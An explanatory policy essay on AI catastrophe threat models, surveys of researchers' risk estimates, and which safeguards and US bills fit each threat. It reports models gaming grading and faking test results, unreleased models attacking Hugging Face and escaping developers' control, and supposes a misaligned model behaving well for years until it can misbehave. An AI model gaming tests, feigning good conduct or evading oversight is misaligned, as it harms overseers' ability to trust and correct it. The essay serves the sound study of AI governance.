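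In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI with human feedback, described two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure. For example, police systems reduce reported crime while actual crime gets worse. People gradually lose the ability to notice or correct such differences. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and cooperate because cooperation is the best way to get it. A war or some other shock then causes many of these systems to fail or turn against people at the same time, and people cannot regain control.

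In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is still that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

The early steps are supported by good evidence, such as the misleading reruns in Epoch AI's experiment. Much less evidence supports the step from gaming a score to seizing power. A model that fakes a test result may have no aim beyond finishing that task, and so no reason to spend years gaining people's trust. But developers increasingly train agents on long tasks, which reward planning ahead, and they cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights.

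Some researchers reject the whole account because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, found that systems at that time could not cause a loss of control and consistently failed on longer tasks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened the argument about ability, and OpenAI's slow discovery of it weakened the argument about monitoring, but neither showed that the models were seeking lasting power.

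### Mistakes and interacting systems

An AI agent that runs a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it didn't know needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues leave such mistakes out of their safety plan because they expect ordinary engineering to make severe harm unlikely. Engineers can test the agent, introduce it in stages and have a separate program check each action.

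Forecasters are more worried about mistakes, though they were asked about smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, experts gave a median estimate of 62 per cent for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm to humanity as a whole, so both views can be right.

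Harm can also come from several systems that each work roughly as their owners intended. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of share futures helped start a sudden crash in the American stock market. Trading programs reacted to falling prices and to one another, and at one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. Futures prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Rewriting one program would probably not have prevented the crash, but the pause, which applied to every program trading on that exchange, helped to end it.

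More capable AI agents could react to one another in the same way in negotiations, cyber defence or a military crisis. Two countries' systems might each treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. Pausing them would be difficult, because two armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading. Shah and colleagues also set structural risks aside, because reducing them often takes new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone.

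### Concentration of power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from many people, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would not need their consent. The danger would increase as the AI got better at following orders, and it would exist even if the AI never malfunctioned.

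Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put AI-driven concentration of power among the most serious risks. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over several rounds, in which they saw one another's reasons and could change their answers. On average, the experts who rated this risk gave an 18 per cent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, or 11 per cent if practical, cost-effective countermeasures were taken. For misalignment, the estimate fell from about 17 per cent to 9 per cent with such countermeasures.

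These percentages are easy to misread. The experts counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to democracy. The power category covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as coups.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered a narrower political outcome, in which at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies have become authoritarian by 2040. Their median estimate of the probability is roughly 25 per cent if AI progress is rapid. Some forecasters thought AI would make surveillance and repression easier. The shift to authoritarianism could happen through elections and new laws, without a coup, so people might have several chances to resist but no obvious moment to do so.

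### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone taking it from them. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI replaces people in these roles, strikes and other refusals to cooperate lose their force. Losing influence in one area can then lead to losing it in another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can spend that money lobbying for laws that favour more automation, which further reduces workers' influence.

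Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison. Their governments can depend less on taxes, and some are much less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people can keep their influence after a government stops needing their money, if strong institutions already exist.

Most accounts of existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, describe a decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that these risks can also accumulate. Years of AI-generated disinformation might leave people unwilling to believe official warnings, while cyberattacks weaken the banks. A long blackout that society would otherwise have survived could then cause a collapse. On this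 view, harms that researchers usually treat as ethical or social problems can also contribute to existential risk.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler path, in which AI takes over most paid work and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Making each model safer would do little to prevent this. Governments would have to manage how society uses AI and make sure people had an income.

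*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because the disruption might stop the progress. People without wages buy less, which could leave AI companies short of money for new data centres, and voters who have lost their jobs might elect politicians who restrict AI.

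A slow process also gives people time to notice and respond, and if AI systems were reliable, people could use them to look for warning signs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that noticing is not enough, because each step may benefit the company or country that takes it, and one that refuses may fall behind.

The early stages of a gradual loss of influence would look much like ordinary automation, so they are hard to identify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. These findings fit the beginning of such a loss, but they also fit a normal period of adjustment.

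None of the four catastrophe metaphors describes this threat well. It has no explosion or outbreak, and people could lose influence even if no country were racing and nobody used AI as a weapon.

### What surveys of researchers show

Surveys can make fear of an AI catastrophe look common or rare among researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* collected predictions from people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) invited people who had recently published AI papers, including those who study AI or apply it in other fields. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared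 experts with American voters. A survey published in 2021 went only to researchers who work on AI safety and governance.

| Survey | When | Researchers who answered | Response rate | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | 75 | 56% | If AI causes an existential catastrophe, a median 50% chance that it happens through misaligned AI |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
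| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Published in 2024 | 120 | 1.5% | Existential risks were less likely than other risks but more damaging |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |
| Field | Published in 2025 | 111 | 10% | 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, based on everyone who started the survey. The 4 per cent in the table is based only on the responses they analysed.

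The 3 per cent for existential risk in O'Donovan's survey is compatible with the 38 to 51 per cent in the 2023 survey, because a researcher can see a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals, especially when asked to name just one thing. Another 4 per cent of answers in O'Donovan's survey concerned alignment and control, and 1 per cent concerned disempowerment. With existential risk, these make up about 8 per cent, or slightly less if some answers fell into two categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 per cent.

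The probabilities in the 2023 survey are rough impressions. Some researchers gave a median 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Others gave a median 10 per cent chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The narrower risk should not be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully.

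Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer surveys. If 25 per cent of all researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and they are twice as likely as the others to respond, they would make up 40 per cent of respondents. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, defends the survey's methods and its higher response rate. AI Impacts found that most types of researcher responded at similar rates, but worried and unworried researchers of the same type could still have responded at different rates.

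Researchers in the 2023 survey doubted one part of the misalignment story, that AI systems would take actions to gain power. Of the eleven traits listed, it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. By contrast, about 82 per cent thought that some leading AI systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

Field found that answers clustered around two views. Some researchers see AI as a controllable tool, while others expect it to become an uncontrollable agent. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. The least worried researchers knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field suggests that better explanations might help, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about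 it. Even so, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of those who think the risks are overstated still take them seriously.

Some researchers reject catastrophic scenarios almost entirely. Field cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers the chance of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, but also Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over decades and that people can control with familiar methods such as audits and limits on access. O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers see AI in roughly this way. But they ran their survey in mid-2024, before AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

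Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Two researchers who agree about how dangerous a very capable AI would be could therefore give very different estimates because they expect different rates of progress.

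People who work on existential risk are more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Forty-three of them also said that work on the risk of people using AI to seize power deserved more resources. But the organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, and some attendees had read memos arguing for that priority before they answered.

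Safety specialists also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. The 2020 survey described five scenarios: war, misuse and three kinds of misalignment. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the median probability for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, but for every scenario at least one researcher gave 70 per cent or more. Over two-thirds of the researchers had become less convinced of the best-known scenario, in which a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. Scenarios not on the list had the highest median, 20 per cent, and most of the ones that researchers described had no published account.

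## Which safeguards fit which threats

Safety specialists disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen, so governments cannot simply prepare for the most likely one. They can instead check whether the conditions each safeguard depends on would hold under each threat model. The table does this for kill switches, treaties, containment and winning the AI race, which some people regard as the best protection.

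| Threat model | Kill switch | Treaty | Containment | Winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Partly. A company can cut off a customer, but not someone running downloaded weights | Partly. Governments all fear terrorists, but a hostile state may cheat | Holds while the weights stay secret and the company screens its users | Partly. A lead gives defenders time to repair software before attackers catch up |
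| Misaligned takeover | Holds early. Later the system may have copies, or people may depend on it too much | Holds if both sides fear losing control more than losing the race, and inspectors can still find the chips | Holds during research and weakens once people use the system | Only if the winner spends its lead on precautions |
| Mistakes | Partly. Many mistakes are over before anyone can react | Mostly unnecessary. Each country can test its own systems | Holds in testing, but a useful system eventually has to act in the world | No. Hurrying leaves less time for testing |
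| Interacting systems | Only where one body can pause everyone, as on a stock exchange | Partly. Hotlines and agreed limits suit a military crisis | Partly. Fewer connections help, but owners want the connections | No. The loser's systems still react to the winner's |
| Concentration of power | No, if the people seizing power hold the switch | Weak. A government can keep a treaty and still use AI against its citizens | No. The system is obeying its owner | No. It may stop a foreign group but gives a domestic one the means |
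| Gradual loss of influence | No. No single system is at fault, and each is useful | Weak. It could ease competition, but inspectors have nothing to count | No. People invite the systems in | No. Winning usually means automating faster |

The four safeguards offer little protection against the threats in the last two rows because all four are meant to stop a system from misbehaving or keep a rival from getting one. When power concentrates or people gradually lose influence, the systems may be doing exactly what their owners want. Competition law, independent courts and fair elections are better protection against these threats, but none of the catastrophe metaphors brings them to mind.

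### When a kill switch costs too much to use

Suppose a misaligned model behaves well for years because it would otherwise lose its position. Its operator has a working switch and should use it when the expected damage from leaving the model on is greater than the cost of turning it off. If p is the probability that the model will cause a disaster, D is the damage and C is the cost of a shutdown, that means

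pD > C, or p > C/D

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. In the model's first month, a shutdown inconveniences a few software teams and costs $10 million, so a 0.01 per cent chance of disaster is enough to justify it. Three years later, hospitals and banks run on the model and a shutdown costs $20 billion, so the operator needs to believe the chance of disaster is at least 20 per cent.

The model's three-year record of good conduct does not help the operator decide whether to shut it down, because a trustworthy model and one waiting for a chance to misbehave would both have produced it. An operator who started with a 5 per cent suspicion should still have one. That suspicion easily justified a shutdown in the first month but no longer does.

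A model with more access can also do more damage, which lowers the threshold again. If D has risen to $1 trillion, a 2 per cent suspicion is enough to justify a $20 billion outage, so an operator with a 5 per cent suspicion should use the switch. But an official who orders the outage on a 5 per cent suspicion will be wrong 19 times out of 20, and few officials would take that risk.

The best way to keep the switch usable is therefore to keep C low. Hospitals and banks could practise working without the model and keep staff who know how. They could also use a second model as a backup, preferably from another developer, since two models that one company trained in the same way might share a hidden aim.

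### A treaty against gradual loss of influence

Arms control is possible when each side fears what the other might do with a weapon. When people lose influence gradually, most of the harm comes from automation in their own country, and their government may gain revenue from that automation. Even if governments wanted limits, they wouldn't know where to set them, because nobody knows how many accountants or soldiers a country can replace before its citizens lose their bargaining power.

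A treaty could still help with competition between countries, which is one reason a government might not dare to slow down alone. In 2021, for example, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals, so that companies would gain less by moving profits abroad. A similar minimum tax on AI companies would let a country tax automation without driving them away. However, the United States has since won an exemption from the main rules for its multinationals, and most leading AI companies are American. Tax revenue could also replace people's wages without restoring the influence they had because their work was needed.

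### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Governments can combine several safeguards, but some conflict. A government that believes it is in a race wants to hide what its models can do, while inspectors need access to training records and the locations of chips. Executive Order 14409, which sets up the White House's voluntary reviews of new models, already leans towards secrecy. It creates a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. In August five Democratic senators complained about the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security (office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). China would have even less reason to trust tests that American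 senators cannot follow. A partial solution is to keep the test questions and attack methods secret but publish the pass mark and the results.

Non-proliferation conflicts with limits on concentrated power. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10 per cent with two holders and about 64 per cent with twenty. This is a strong argument for having few holders, but those few would decide who else may use the technology and on what terms.

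A bill from July shows the same conflict on a smaller scale. It would let AI companies share information about risks and agree to delay or limit high-risk models, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). That could slow a race between companies, but competition law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. The bill tries to separate safety agreements from anticompetitive ones by requiring companies to give written notice first and to act solely to reduce security risks.

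Restricting access to models that are good at hacking can also leave defenders without them. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a House bill that would require AI companies to give developers of critical open-source software access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. Much commercial software depends on this code, and some of it has only a few volunteer maintainers. But attackers can pose as volunteers. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had spent about two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, then inserted a back door. Companies can reduce this risk by giving developers monitored, revocable access instead of the model weights.

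### The case for resilience

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than on non-proliferation. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email that a salesperson would use legitimately. Email providers can check who is sending what to whom, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defence at that stage.

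They argue that non-proliferation requires every capable developer in the world to comply, even as the cost of building a given model keeps falling. It also leaves society dependent on a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone. They prefer to strengthen many defences at once, such as by protecting whistleblowers, requiring incident reports and giving defenders better tools. These measures would be useful even if their forecast of slow change were wrong. Some would also make a shutdown less disruptive or help against a gradual loss of influence, where the four safeguards in the table do little.

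People who expect faster change reply that resilience needs time between the first small harm and the largest one. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argued that people already adopt AI quickly, even for serious work, and that AI research could speed up inside a few companies without wider adoption. The July attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because unreleased models carried it out. But Hugging Face recovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

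A stronger objection is that society cannot recover from some harms. Banks survive fraud and can learn from it, but people could not learn from a successful takeover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in 2019. He argued that some technology might make mass destruction so easy that governments would have to prevent almost every attempt, because one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

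The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In late 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project wrote together that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon. They also agreed that transparency is valuable and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) suggests a way to tell which camp is right, which is to check whether audits, deliberate attacks by testers and incident reports reliably reduce harm, a sign that ordinary institutions are coping, or whether harm grows faster than oversight.

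Until that is clear, delay and resilience can support each other. Restricting a dangerous model for six months helps much more if people spend those months repairing software, and restrictions that will eventually fail are a poor plan on their own.

### Aviation, banks and product safety

Makrehchi's nuclear comparison leads to audits and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. He thinks treaties may be too slow. Comparing AI to aviation, banking or consumer products leads to similar measures without any reference to weapons.

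Aircraft makers must show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. They cannot fly a billion test hours, so they combine tests of parts with backup systems and a detailed argument about how the parts could fail. AI developers understand the inner workings of their models less well, so they have far less basis for such an argument. If they rely on tests alone, 30,000 independent trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which a misaligned system might not.

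Safety cases can fail even for machines that engineers understand. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because people already assumed the aircraft was safe. Aviation's greatest strength is that investigators study each crash to prevent the next one, but this works only if someone is left to investigate the first disaster.

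Safeguards borrowed from banking suit the threat from interacting AI systems, since financial regulators test how a shock would spread and can pause trading. Banking's history also shows why auditors need to be independent. Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies earned fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. AI safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but this will not solve the problem if developers can choose lenient ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have required Congress's audit office to report each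 year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Banking is a poorer guide to recovery, because a central bank can lend to a failing bank, but there is no equivalent way to restore a country's control over its AI.

**Product safety.** *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the FRONTIER Act, compares independent verification to a crash test. Courts can also make manufacturers pay for the harm they cause, but this is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that to prevent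 the disaster.

Some proposals would reduce liability further. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers certified by government-authorised private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This could attract companies to a voluntary scheme, but certification would have to replace the deterrent effect of those lawsuits. Treating AI as a product-safety problem also misses harm from products that work perfectly, such as an AI system that faithfully helps its owner seize power.

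### The SAFE AI Act, provision by provision

Many of these ideas appear in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released the text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious bills before Congress. The draft has six main provisions.

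*Government evaluators inside AI companies* would test models for misuse, mistakes and misalignment before the companies used them internally or released them. Large American banks already have government examiners on site, so the idea doesn't depend on a catastrophe metaphor. Banks also show its limits, since supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023 but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The July attack took place during testing, so evaluators would have to watch the tests as well as read the results.

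*Binding standards and a power to block releases* are meant to give evaluators' findings legal force, and product safety is enough to justify them. In July 2026 nobody was legally required to listen to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different framework because it would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, which would make the rule only as strong as the agency's capacity.

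*Emergency orders to halt a model* are effectively kill switches, and they work best when the dangerous model is on its developer's own computers. The runaway metaphor fits them, but so does a comparison to an ordinary product recall.

*Liability for unintended actions* would make developers legally responsible for harm their models do to third parties. It suits mistakes and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Courts have long held people who use explosives responsible for the damage even if they were careful, and the same reasoning applies to AI developers. This liability would not cover a developer that deliberately used its AI to gain power.

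*Limits on the pace of development* are the most unusual provision. CAISI could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs to development, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The provision addresses the threat of AI research accelerating beyond human control, and it draws more than any other on the picture of a runaway reaction. A plainer reason for it is that evaluators need time to test one model before the next arrives. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked in July for tools to pace automated AI development deliberately, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. CAISI would find limits on inputs such as compute easier to enforce than limits on capability. METR could estimate Anthropic's recent speed-up only within a wide range,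 and a company near its limit could dispute such a figure for months.

Safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties help against most threats that begin inside a company, and aviation provides a good precedent for the reports. States could also adopt stricter rules, whereas a Senate draft would have combined a duty of care for AI companies with a ban on state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

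None of these provisions does much about concentration of power or a gradual loss of influence. The bill would even give the Commerce Secretary more power over the AI industry, so courts and Congress would need to watch how it was used. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a compute threshold fixed when the bill passed would be about five times too high by then.

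The sponsors themselves hardly use the catastrophe metaphors. Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that no industry gets to police itself, and she points to models that have hacked other companies. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework". Senator Adam Schiff, whose rival MONITOR Act would require government approval before a release, uses more dramatic language. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he asks whether Congress is "asleep at the wheel as we hurtle towards AGI". However, his main precedent is Congress's failure to regulate social media, and he praises independent monitors inside companies, a remedy that has little to do with steering or brakes.

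### Whether a metaphor only has to win attention

People who use catastrophe metaphors can fairly say that they meant them to get busy politicians to listen, not to serve as blueprints, and that experts can work out the remedy later. The history of the two 2023 warnings partly supports this. The Future of Life Institute organised one and the Center for AI Safety organised the other. In September 2026 the institute and the center's advocacy arm both signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories ask for binding standards and independent audits, and argue that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules for their products, without mentioning warheads or viruses.

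But metaphors may not explain much of the attention. The letter, Jacobs and Schiff all cite AI systems that escaped their developers' control. The older warnings may have helped politicians understand those incidents, though nobody has measured this, and Congress might have reacted much the same way without the warnings.

But politicians may adopt the remedy a metaphor suggests before experts have finished assessing it. After the Titanic sank in 1912, new laws required ships to carry more lifeboats. In July 1915, the owners of the Eastland, a Great Lakes steamer that was already top-heavy, added lifeboats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. Requiring more lifeboats was sensible for most ships, but someone needed to check whether the Eastland could carry them safely.

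Lawmakers can make that kind of check easier by describing the danger directly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. Engineers can check whether a proposed safeguard would prevent each of these, which is much harder when the danger is described with a word like "runaway".
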